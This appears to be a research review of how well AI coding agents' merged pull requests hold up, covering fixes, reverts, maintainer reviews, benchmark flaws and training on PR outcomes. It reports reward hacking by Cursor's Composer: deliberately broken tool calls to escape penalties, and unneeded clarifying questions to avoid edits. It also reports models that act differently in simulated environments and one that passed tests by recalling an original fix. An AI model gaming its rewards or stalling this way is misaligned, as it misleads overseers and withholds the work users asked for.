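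Overlapping files were poor evidence that a later change fixed a fault in merged agent code. Among the 4,505 agent merges with a full 30 days of data, 22.9% had a possible follow-up fix but only 4.5% had a verified one, so relying on overlapping files would have overstated the problem about fivefold. To check whether each possible fix corrected a fault in the original change, the researchers labelled 50 pairs of merges and possible fixes themselves and had a language model judge the rest. A researcher rechecked 60 of the fixes that the model had accepted and found that 54 were genuine.

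Over a period that both datasets covered, 74 of 2,012 agent merges (3.7%) and 95 of 4,063 human merges (2.3%) needed a verified fix. Within the same repositories, agent merges had 1.62 times the odds of human merges of needing a fix (confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

The relative difference is large, but it amounts to about 13 extra fixes per thousand merges. The result also comes from early agents, mostly Devin and Codex in its first weeks. The human data end on 28 June 2025, and every merge needed 30 days of follow-up, so the comparison stops in late May, about two weeks after Codex's launch. It includes four merges from Cursor and no verified fixes of Copilot's work.

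The agent that made the original change opened 69.6% of the verified fixes to agents' work, and people opened 27.4%. People opened 89.1% of the fixes to human merges. A user may have found an agent's bug and told Codex to repair it, so the 69.6% figure doesn't show that agents noticed their own mistakes.

Pull requests that took more work before merging, measured by commits, were more likely to need fixing later. Within a repository, and for the same number of files, a pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of a follow-up fix. This may be because difficult changes need more correction at every stage.

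### Reverts

A revert seems a clearer sign of failure than a later fix, because it removes the change instead of repairing it. Kraishan followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and found that projects reverted 6.1% of Codex's and 11.5% of those by people, which means Codex's had half the odds of being reverted. Devin's rate was 14.5%, or 1.31 times the odds for people. The other three agents' rates did not differ significantly from the human rate.

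The ranking by reverts differs from the one by follow-up fixes, most of all for Codex:

| Agent | Verified fix within 30 days | Revert within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5.5% | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 5.2% | 11.4% |
| Devin | 3.7% | 14.5% |
| Copilot | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Code | 3.2% | 10.5% |

(The first column comes from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, who had only 63 Claude Code merges and 153 from Cursor. The second comes from Kraishan.)

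Codex's code needed the most fixes but had the fewest reverts. Both could be true because Codex's users often merge its work within minutes and can have Codex fix any bugs they find, so they have little reason to undo the original change. Devin's users may correct more of its work before merging, and reverting might make more sense for a change that still turns out badly.

The revert rates are less reliable than they look. Kraishan's method checks the commits that touched a pull request's most-changed file during the next 90 days and flags those whose messages look like reverts. It doesn't check that the commit undid that particular pull request, so in a busy file it may count the revert of a different change. It also misses cases where people remove code without calling it a revert.

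The human rate of 11.5% suggests that false matches are common. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found verified fixes for only 2.3% of human merges. They used a shorter window and more popular repositories, but developers are unlikely to remove changes five times as often as they correct them.

Codex's low revert rate may also come from the repositories it was used in. Kraishan took the human pull requests from 810 repositories that agents also used, but the revert figures include agent merges from all 2,807 repositories. Agents opened only 9,750 pull requests in those 810, so at least 58% of the 23,248 agent merges in the revert comparison came from projects with no human pull requests in the sample. If Codex's users worked in quieter repositories, their files would have fewer reverts of any kind. Repositories with Devin's code tend to have more contributors, which could raise Devin's rate.

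### Churn and survival

Churn counts later edits of any kind. Kraishan measured it as the number of later commits to a pull request's most-changed file, divided by the number of lines the pull request changed. Claude Code had by far the lowest churn, with a median of 0.5 commits per 100 changed lines, compared with 5.3 for people.

Most of that difference probably comes from the division. Claude Code's typical pull request changed 495 lines and the typical human one 52, so two or three later commits would give a churn of about 0.5 for Claude Code and 5 for a person. Without the division, the difference between Claude Code and people was negligible.

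Following individual lines until somebody changes or deletes them is more informative. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) did this in *Will It Survive?* for 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 repositories, comparing agents with people within each repository. They calculated a hazard ratio, which is the rate at which people or agents modified the agents' lines divided by the rate for human lines. With every pull request weighted equally, the ratio was 0.83, so agents' code lasted slightly longer. When they weighted every line equally instead, the ratio was 0.91 and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

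Copilot and Codex accounted for the longer survival, and Devin's code lasted about as long as human code.

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) then tested how much such results depend on the method by repeating the analysis in 88 ways, varying choices such as how to track a line that moves. For agents other than Devin, taken as a group, nearly every version pointed to code that lasted longer than human code, mostly because of Copilot. For Devin, the result changed with the method. When the statistics treated every line as independent, 15 of the 22 versions that compared Devin's code with human code from all the repositories showed that people modified Devin's code sooner. Lines in one project often change together, and after the analysis allowed for that, only 3 of the 22 still showed this. None of the versions that compared code within the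 same repositories did.

One pull request supplied 42% of Devin's lines, which helps explain the instability. Few projects had code from both Devin and people, so this comparison could have missed a fairly large difference.

Even a perfect survival figure would be weak evidence of whether the code works. People keep editing a popular feature to extend it, and a broken function can survive for years if nobody calls it. Fixes and reverts partly share this problem, since somebody has to notice a fault before they can correct it. For example, the java-util code would have counted as a success until somebody inserted keys in an order that exposed the bug.

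The reason for an edit matters more than the number of edits. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked every line added to 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026 and classified the commits that later changed them. Developers modified agents' code and human code at similar rates overall, but they made corrective changes, such as bug and security fixes, to agents' code at a 46% higher rate.

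That result depends on how researchers identify corrections. When Rahman and colleagues applied a similar design to their own data, agents' code received about a third fewer corrections than human code if keywords took priority in labelling the commits, and 37% more if language models did. Neither difference was statistically significant. Keywords are a crude guide because a commit that began with "fix:" counted as a correction even if it only tidied the code's style. After adjusting for labelling errors, they found that about a quarter of the commits that modified code were corrections, whether an agent or a person had written the code.

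Xia and Miller's labels were probably more accurate than those keywords, since they agreed closely with a person's labels on a sample of 100 commits. Their result is also in the same direction as the one from verified follow-up fixes, which used different data and a different method. The evidence suggests that merged agent code needed somewhat more correction than human code in 2025 and early 2026, though the size of the difference is uncertain.

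Rahman and colleagues found that humans made 87.7% of the commits that modified agents' code, counting every later edit over at least five months. This is compatible with the finding that the same agent opened 69.6% of follow-up fixes, which covers only verified repairs in the first 30 days. When agents did modify agents' code, it was nearly always their own.

The extra work also varied between projects. Xia and Miller estimate that each ten-point increase in the share of changes a project merged without review was associated with about 6% more maintenance of its agents' code. At that rate, a project that skipped review half the time would have around 26% more maintenance than one that skipped it a tenth of the time. Skipping review may not be the cause, because projects that skip it may be careless in other ways too. Weak testing and existing problems in the code also seemed to go with more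 maintenance, though neither association was statistically significant.

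## Do maintainers catch what automated tests miss?

Maintainers who review code carefully catch problems that automated tests miss. In the most careful study, they would have merged only about 39% of the AI-written patches that had passed a benchmark's tests. But they also rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their projects had previously merged, so a single decision is a noisy label. Some tests also reject correct code.

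A test checks only the behaviour that its author thought to test. A maintainer can also check whether a change duplicates an existing function, touches files it should have left alone, or will be hard to alter later. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a C++ program in which all warnings had to go through a new function, `LOG_WARNING`. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the standard error stream. The program prints the same text either way, so a test of its output would pass. But if `LOG_WARNING` were later changed to write to a file, only the first line of these warnings would reach the file. Under the criteria for this task, that is a reason to refuse the change.

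### METR's maintainer study

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published the main study in March 2026. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that engineers screened for fairness.

METR recruited four active maintainers to review 296 AI patches and 47 human patches, which together covered 95 issues. Two of the maintainers were from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one was from the documentation tool Sphinx and one was from the testing tool pytest. The AI patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The projects had merged the human patches when the issues were new.

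The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the repositories as they stood before each fix. They knew that some patches came from people, but METR didn't tell them which. For each patch, they either accepted it or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how far it had got towards being mergeable.

Nearly all the AI patches they saw had passed the tests. METR assumed that maintainers would refuse any patch that failed.

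On average, the share of patches that maintainers would merge was 34.9 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests. After METR adjusted for noise in the maintainers' decisions, the gap was 24.2 points (standard error 2.7). These gaps imply that about 58% of the patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

Those levels are out of date, because the models are from mid-2024 to late 2025 and current ones are far stronger. The comparison is still useful because it applies two standards to the same patches.

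The gap looks even larger when expressed as task length. METR estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could pass the tests half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes, but that maintainers would accept half its patches only on tasks that take about 8 minutes. Both durations are rough because SWE-bench tasks don't vary much in length and METR had to extrapolate.

### Reasons for refusal

The maintainers could choose from three main reasons for rejecting a patch. It could fail at its core function, because it didn't fix the issue or had bugs. It could break other code in the project. Or its quality could be poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

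Tests are supposed to catch code that doesn't work or that breaks other code, so rejections for those reasons suggest that the benchmark's tests had gaps. Some of the objections may have been mistaken, though, because the maintainers had no CI results to check them against. Rejections for poor quality are different, because none of the benchmark's tests checked for it.

Maintainers' reasons for rejecting test-passing patches changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 51 test-passing patches in the study, up from 30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more that didn't solve the problem. They accepted only slightly more patches from Opus 4 than from 3.7 Sonnet, though more of Opus 4's failures were only about quality. Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on quality, which barely showed in the test scores because it had 63 passing patches and Opus 4 had 60.

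### Adjusting for noise

METR included the human patches to find out how often its maintainers would refuse work that had been good enough to merge. They accepted only 68% of it, or about 32 of the 47 patches. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by that figure:

$$\text{adjusted rate} = \frac{\text{share accepted}}{0.68}$$

If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50%, meaning they accepted its patches half as often as the human-written ones. The test scores don't need this correction because every human-written patch passes the tests.

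To read the adjusted rate as the share of patches that deserve merging, one also has to assume that maintainers never accept a bad patch. Let $q$ be the share that deserve merging and $\alpha$ the chance that a maintainer accepts one that doesn't. Then

$$\text{share accepted} = 0.68\,q + \alpha(1-q)$$

Maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI patches that passed the tests. The share that deserved merging was 58% if $\alpha$ is zero and 51% if $\alpha$ is 10%. METR says maintainers would refuse roughly half of the test-passing patches even after the adjustment, an estimate that is slightly too high if $\alpha$ is zero and about right if it is 10%.

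The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. The true rate could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. Across that range, the model with 34% of its patches accepted would have an adjusted rate between 43% and 63%.

Many of the refused human patches were close to mergeable. Maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way there. When METR counted any patch that reached this lower bar as a success, the gap between tests and maintainers was 23.8 points before adjustment. Adjusting by dividing by 85% instead of 68% would bring the gap to about 18 points. Disagreement over finishing touches therefore seems to explain some of the gap, but not most of it.

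### What one merge decision is worth

Suppose 50 out of 100 patches deserve merging, and maintainers accept 68% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. They would merge 34 good patches and 5 bad ones, and refuse 16 good patches and 45 bad ones. About 13% of the merges would be wrong, compared with about 26% of the refusals. The 10% is an assumption, because METR had no set of patches known to be bad. Still, under careful review, a merge could easily be a more reliable label than a refusal.

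Adding reviewers would help only if their disagreements were random. If each reviewer independently had a 68% chance of accepting a good patch, a majority of three would accept it 76% of the time. But if a project's standards had risen since the original merge, all three might reject the patch for the same reason. METR's data can't distinguish random disagreement from a change in standards, because only one maintainer judged each patch in the main analysis.

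Reviewers do disagree. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues, 2021) describes a patch to Qt, a toolkit for building user interfaces. One reviewer approved it, then another blocked it because they thought its scope was too narrow. The reviewers discussed it for five days without agreeing. A month later the patch's author, who had contributed several times before, abandoned it and never sent another patch to that part of Qt. A dataset of outcomes would list this as an ordinary rejection.

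### Limits of the study

The biggest limitation is that the models had one attempt at each issue. Developers usually revise their work after a review, and *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* found that agents' pull requests succeed when they go through rounds of specific feedback and move towards what the reviewer wants. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, and doesn't argue that the models were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards.

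Some of the conditions favoured the models. METR deleted leftover debugging files from the models' patches and told the maintainers to ignore missing tests. Other conditions may have put the models at a disadvantage. A maintainer could have recognised a human patch that their project had merged years earlier and judged it more leniently, which would raise the 68% and lower every model's adjusted rate. The maintainers also had no CI, only METR's assurance that the patches had passed a set of tests, and they were judging old issues by today's standards.

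After adjustment, the gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so we can't tell whether their gaps reflect the project's standards or the maintainer's own strictness. Seeing the same issue several times doesn't seem to have made the maintainers harsher, since METR found no sign that their decisions changed over successive rounds.

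METR also found that merge rates were rising more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5). This result is fragile. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) if the analysis includes only models that were the best available when released, and it reverses in scikit-learn. A forum post, *Are LLMs not getting better?*, concluded from the merge data that models hadn't improved at programming for over a year. The data cover only five models, a mix of top-tier and mid-tier releases, which is too little to support that conclusion.

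### An earlier comparison and newer models

METR made a smaller comparison the year before in *Research Update* (2025). An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the tests from the original human pull requests. METR's own staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's patches and found that none was ready to merge.

Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one had a fault in its core function. The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a test-passing patch mergeable, about a third of the time the original developers took for a typical task. Human solutions to these tasks averaged over 500 lines, compared with 17 in the 2026 study. The reviewers weren't maintainers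 of the projects, and METR describes the time estimates as very rough.

Nobody appears to have repeated the blind review with 2026 models. The nearest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the maker of Devin. More than 20 open-source developers built its tasks from repositories they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They listed the requirements a change must meet for them to accept it, and a solution that fails any of these scores zero. A solution that meets them all gets a score that depends on further criteria, such as readability.

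When FrontierCode launched in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a revised version, which also gives zero to runs in which the model unfairly looked up a solution online. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 54.6% on that version. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) then introduced larger tasks and more requirements. On this version, Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%.

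*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) reports higher scores on a different set of 100 tasks. Practising engineers wrote the tasks, again with requirements meant to reflect what a maintainer would refuse. Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. Unlike most benchmarks drawn from old pull requests, this one awards partial credit. On 80 of the tasks, no model got full marks in all five of its runs.

These results suggest that models have become better at meeting maintainers' standards but still often fall short on hard tasks. They don't update METR's 24-point gap, because neither benchmark measures a merge rate or has a maintainer read each patch. FrontierCode grades patches with tests, scripts and a language model that judges code quality, and Pigott's benchmark relies mostly on executable checks. Cognition also competes with the companies whose models it ranks.

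### Careful review and everyday merging

METR paid its maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. Everyday merges rarely get that much attention. Many of the merged agent PRs in Amplifying's sample had no human reviewer, and some of the merged performance fixes that Qi and colleagues re-ran did not significantly improve performance.

The same problem occurs in refactoring. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) reports that projects merged 73.5% of the agents' refactoring pull requests in its sample. Many of the merged pull requests added new warnings from Pylint, which checks Python code for errors and poor style, although they often removed old ones too. Some added warnings from Bandit, a security checker, and were merged without any visible discussion of security.

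Everyday reviewers usually also know, or can guess, that an agent wrote the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, changes that had passed CI. For refactoring, 146 respondents rated the AI-generated version lower than the human one, and 21 rated it higher. For added tests, 81 rated it lower and 39 rated it higher. The changes were hypothetical, and it may be sensible to ask for more explanation of an agent's work. But these answers mean that the same code could get a different label depending on who seems to have written it, which METR's design was meant to prevent.

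METR's result is therefore evidence about what maintainers can notice when they look closely, but it gives little evidence about how much of what they notice is reflected in GitHub's merge records.

### When the tests are wrong

When a maintainer's decision differs from a test result, either could be wrong. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench use tests from the pull request that fixed the issue, which the developer wrote to check one particular solution.

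OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, all of which OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

| Flaw | Share of audited tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests require implementation details that the task never specified | 35.5% |
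| Tests check for extra features that the task never mentioned | 18.8% |
| Other problems | 5.1% |

In one task from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`. The issue doesn't mention that name, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function crashes the tests. In another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, the original pull request fixed three bugs, but the task describes only one. Models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

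*SWE-sweep* (2026), a benchmark for finding and fixing bugs, gives similar examples from its screening of candidate tasks. One test required the exact wording of an error message that the original fix had introduced.

A model can pass tests like these by remembering the original fix. OpenAI found an example in GPT-5.2's reasoning on a task from the web framework Django. The model used its knowledge of the release notes to identify `edit_only`, a parameter that the tests needed but the task didn't explicitly ask for.

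The flawed tasks make up at least 16% of the benchmark, more than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had estimated. This casts doubt on METR's assumption that maintainers would refuse every patch that failed the tests. METR checked 31 failed patches covering 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected valid work, but it hadn't chosen those patches at random. In the extreme case, where the models had written an acceptable patch for every flawed task and failed the tests each time, the adjusted gap would shrink from 24 points to about 8. The models of that period surely didn't do that well on such hard tasks, so most of the gap probably remains.

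OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, and others are so thin that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers considered thin tests the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in OpenAI's automated review.

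Merged code is also an unreliable reference for correct solutions. When Cognition and its maintainers built FrontierCode 2.0, their audits often found subtle faults in solutions taken from the original projects, and the final reference solution differs from the original pull request in 80% of the tasks. In one task, an auditing agent found a security vulnerability in the project's own version, and Cognition reported the vulnerability to the maintainers.

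## How do pull request outcomes enter model training?

Most published training methods use merges to choose which changes a model imitates or which patch counts as the right answer. No laboratory appears to have published an account of using reinforcement learning to reward a coding model when a maintainer merges its pull request and penalize it when someone closes it. In the closest public examples, Cursor trained a model on its users' reactions, and Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on merge labels.

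### Merged pull requests as examples

The simplest method is to collect merged pull requests and train a model to reproduce them. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, built a dataset called Clean-PR this way. They started with 16.4 million pull requests from 274,000 public repositories and looked for several kinds of problem:

| Problem | Share of pull requests |
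|---|---|
| No change to core source code | 38.1% |
| Suspected bot activity | 25.1% |
| Neither merged nor approved | 24.5% |
| Original file or diff missing | 13.7% |
| Change could not be reproduced exactly | 4.1% |

(A pull request could have more than one problem.)

Only 3.05 million pull requests, or 18.6%, had none of these problems. The researchers then dropped any that changed more than five core files, applied length limits, and kept at most 2,000 from each repository so that a few large projects wouldn't dominate. That left 2.02 million pull requests in 12 programming languages.

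The researchers also changed the format of the edits. A standard diff gives the line numbers of each change, and these become wrong if someone adds a line further up the file. Clean-PR instead gives a short passage that occurs exactly once in the file, followed by its replacement. The researchers applied each replacement to the old file and kept the example only if the result matched the pull request's version exactly. This check shows that the example copies the change faithfully, but it doesn't run the code. Where a pull request referred to an issue, they added the issue's text, because a description like "Fixes #123" leaves out what was wrong.

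Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba, was trained on this data and then on about 75,000 smaller exercises in finding the right file, finding the right lines and writing the patch. The table shows the share of problems each version solved in one attempt on two SWE-bench sets, Lite (300 problems) and Verified (500).

| Training | Lite | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version | 10.7% | 18.3% |
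| Exercises only | 11.3% | 17.6% |
| Pull requests prepared in an older style, then exercises | 15.7% | 20.4% |
| Clean-PR, then exercises | 24.3% | 30.6% |

The headline gains of 13.6 and 12.3 points compare the last row with Alibaba's version. The second row is a better baseline for testing the pull request data, because both models did the exercises. The gain over that row is 13.0 points on each set. The scores are low by current standards, but the gains are large. The same data also helped a 7-billion-parameter model, and the 32-billion-parameter model when it worked as an agent.

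We can't tell how much of the gain came from using merged pull requests. The older-style dataset differed from Clean-PR in format, included configuration files and lacked linked issues. In tests on the Python examples, going back to ordinary diffs lowered the Verified score by 3.4 points, and removing the linked issues lowered it by 2.1. No reported comparison measures the effect of adding the unmerged pull requests back.

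The filter also accepts any merged pull request, including those merged by their own authors. It identifies bots by patterns such as "bot" or "automated" in the username, so it would miss most work by Codex and Claude Code, which usually appears under a person's account. Anyone who applied the same steps to pull requests from 2026 would therefore be training partly on the output of other models.

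### Merged patches as reference answers

A merged patch can also serve as a reference answer in training. In February 2025, when today's coding agents were starting to appear, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (*SWE-RL*, 2025) used merged patches this way for reinforcement learning at Meta. They collected GitHub activity from January 2015 to August 2024 and kept the 24 million merged pull requests. Removing bots, empty changes and other noise left about 11 million. For training, they selected pull requests that fixed a bug described in a linked issue.

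The model received the issue and the relevant files and had to write a fix. The files included some that needed no change, because in earlier experiments models had learned to edit every file they were shown. The reward for an attempt was

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output had the wrong format} \\ \text{similarity}(\text{model's patch}, \text{merged patch}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

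A standard Python tool for comparing text calculated the similarity as $2M/T$, where $M$ is the number of matching characters and $T$ is the combined length of the two patches, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

This reward measures similarity to the merged patch, which can differ a lot from correctness. Suppose the merged patch is 200 characters long and the fix depends on the comparison `>=`. An otherwise identical patch with `>` would score $2 \times 199 / 399$, or 0.997, even though the bug might still be there. A correct fix of 200 characters that shares only 60 with the merged patch would score 0.30. GRPO, the algorithm that Wei and colleagues used, would then make the wrong patch more likely and the correct one less likely.

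The advantage is that comparing two pieces of text takes almost no compute, whereas most old repositories are hard to build and run. Each training step used 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, so the method scored about 820,000 patches over 1,600 steps without running any of them.

Despite the crude reward, the resulting model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, which Wei and colleagues believed was the best result at the time for a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. This score isn't comparable with Clean-PR's 30.6% because Wei and colleagues' system generated 500 patches for each problem and used tests to help choose one. The model also improved at mathematics and other tasks outside the training data.

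In this method, the maintainer judged a patch written by someone other than the model, often years earlier. Nobody reviews the model's own patches, so the model can't learn whether a maintainer would accept a different solution. Any fault in the merged patch also becomes part of the reference solution.

Later developers have mostly used test results as the reward. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3-Coder, GLM-4.5 and MiniMax-M1 among the models trained by reinforcement learning with feedback from running code.

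### Training towards reviewers' preferences

OpenAI has said that it trained codex-1 to write code that suits pull request reviewers, but it hasn't published how it measured their preferences. Codex-1 is a version of o3 that powered Codex at its launch in May 2025. In a safety document for the launch, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had used reinforcement learning on real-world coding tasks to produce code that "closely mirrors human style and PR preferences". The training also taught the model to follow instructions precisely and to keep running tests until they passed.

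Hanson Wang, a researcher who helped train codex-1, said in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI Codex Team* that OpenAI's earlier reasoning models did very well in programming competitions but weren't very good at writing mergeable code. Their code often didn't match the taste or style of professional engineers, and much of the work on codex-1 went into correcting this.

Alexander Embiricos, the product lead, compared the training to an engineer's first three years in a job. The model had to learn how to write a good pull request title and description, match the style of the existing code, test its work well and show that it had. Some of these skills improve how the change looks to a reviewer rather than the code itself.

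Tests clearly had a role in training. Embiricos recalled showing Hanson Wang the repository of a startup OpenAI had acquired, as a possible training environment. Wang asked where the unit tests were, because the agent uses them to check its work, but there were none. The team had to create realistic environments for the model to learn in.

Neither source explains where the rest of the reward came from. OpenAI could have asked engineers to compare patches, trained a reward model on old pull requests, or had another model grade the code against a list of criteria. It couldn't have trained the launch model on the outcomes of the public Codex pull requests in AIDev, because those came after the launch. It could have used them to train later models, but it doesn't appear to have said whether it did.

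If the training succeeded, it may be one reason maintainers merged so many of Codex's pull requests in 2025. Merge rates can't confirm this, because Codex's users also discarded bad attempts before opening a pull request and often worked in repositories with lenient review.

### Live responses from users

Cursor has gone further and trained its Composer model on people's reactions to the model's own work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the method, which Cursor had already used for Tab, its code-completion model.

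Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments. These can reproduce a computer quite accurately, but it is much harder to simulate the person who gives the instructions and judges the result. Cursor avoids that problem by learning from real users, in a repeating cycle:

1. Cursor gives users the current version of Composer and collects billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from their interactions with it.
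2. Cursor's software turns the users' responses into rewards.
3. The training system adjusts the model's weights to make well-received behaviour more likely.
4. Cursor runs the new version on a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that it hasn't become worse at something.
5. If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one for users.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. As a result, the feedback comes from the version that Cursor is training, or nearly the same one. Jackson and colleagues write that training on an older version's interactions would be harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data, the signal is noisy, and Cursor needs large batches to make progress.

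This schedule wouldn't work with merges. Composer's users usually respond within an hour of an edit, but the median decided pull request from Copilot in AIDev-pop took 13 hours, in which time Cursor could have released two newer versions.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
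| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

These are modest improvements in things that users care about. Cursor doesn't give the number of users or a margin of error, or say whether the first two changes are relative or in percentage points. The measures may also overlap with the rewards used in training, since both come from users' responses.

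#### Broken tool calls

Composer learned two ways to avoid negative rewards without doing better work. One involved tool calls, the commands a model issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, presumably because it looked like a technical error. Composer learned to issue invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward.

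A model can learn to make broken calls without understanding the training system. When an honest attempt fails, training makes that behaviour less likely and all other behaviours relatively more likely. Broken calls never received a penalty, so they would have become steadily more common on difficult tasks.

Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. A reward based only on decided pull requests would have a similar gap, because it would not penalize attempts that led to no decision.

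#### Unnecessary questions

The other problem, which was harder to fix, was that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor found that nothing in the reward reversed this incentive, so without a correction the model would have made fewer and fewer edits.

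Jackson and colleagues noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function until the rate of editing stabilised. They don't publish the new function. They couldn't penalise every question, because Cursor wants Composer to ask when an instruction is ambiguous.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk with live users but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will react badly if it isn't. Each hack then works like a bug report for the training system. The argument is partly convincing, but it relies on users noticing the hack. A user who gets a sensible-sounding question has little reason to complain, and Cursor caught the problem through its own monitoring.

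Simulations have their own weakness. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, said that models can sometimes recognise a simulated environment, and that they then try tricks that earn more reward there and behave differently than they would with real users.

#### Later versions of Composer

Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks, with users returning every few hours or less often. Feedback would become rarer but clearer, and much more like a decision on a pull request, because users would be judging a finished piece of work. They also want to adapt Composer to particular organisations, whose standards may differ.

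Cursor's publications on its later models put more emphasis on simulation. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) credits further training on code, reinforcement learning in environments that closely match real use, and the development of rewards for the model's behaviour. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes harder environments and work on how the model communicates and how much effort it puts into a task. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor has not disclosed the source of the additional training data for Composer 2.5. It is therefore unclear whether Cursor also trains on the outcomes of the pull requests its agent opens.

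### Agents' code as training data

Agents' code also returns to training through public datasets, sometimes deliberately. *AgentPack* (Zi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contains about 1.9 million code changes that Claude Code, Codex and Cursor's agent helped write on public GitHub between 1 April and 7 October 2025. Claude Code accounts for 57% of them, Codex for 36% and Cursor for 10%. These shares exceed 100% because the paper's counts for each agent add up to slightly more than its total.

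The researchers searched an archive of GitHub activity for signs of each agent. They identified Claude Code by its co-author line in pushed commits, Cursor by its agent's email address, and Codex by links to Codex tasks in the descriptions of newly opened pull requests. They then downloaded the repositories to get the code and removed changes to a folder where JavaScript projects often store third-party software.

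None of these steps checks whether anyone merged the change. Codex pull requests enter the dataset because someone opened them, and Claude Code commits because someone pushed them, perhaps to an experimental branch. Zi and colleagues write that the changes "may have passed through human selection and review" and treat this as an indirect sign of quality. Elsewhere they say more confidently that programmers accepted the changes and integrated them into their projects.

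Many of the 669,615 Codex changes in AgentPack probably weren't merged. Maintainers had merged about 83% of Codex's pull requests in AIDev-pop when that dataset ended. At the same rate, more than 110,000 of the AgentPack changes would have been still open or closed without being merged. Some of these may be missing from AgentPack because their branches no longer existed when the researchers downloaded the code, but that would also have removed some merged changes.

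People still do some of the selection. They often delete an agent's useless results before those reach GitHub, and Zi and colleagues expect that most failed attempts never appear there. People also edit agents' code before they share it. The Codex entries can even include later commits by other people, because the researchers downloaded the whole pull request. This selection and editing may improve the training examples, but they make the examples less useful as a record of what the agents could do.

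Training on AgentPack helped some models. Zi and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on about 119,000 changes to Python code from the dataset. They tested the models on HumanEvalFix, where a model has to repair a faulty function, and compared AgentPack with EditCoder, an earlier dataset of human commits.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After EditCoder | After AgentPack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekCoder 1.3B | 19% | 20% | 32% |
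| DeepSeekCoder 6.7B | 39% | 45% | 50% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 24% | 28% | 36% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 34% | 33% | 34% |

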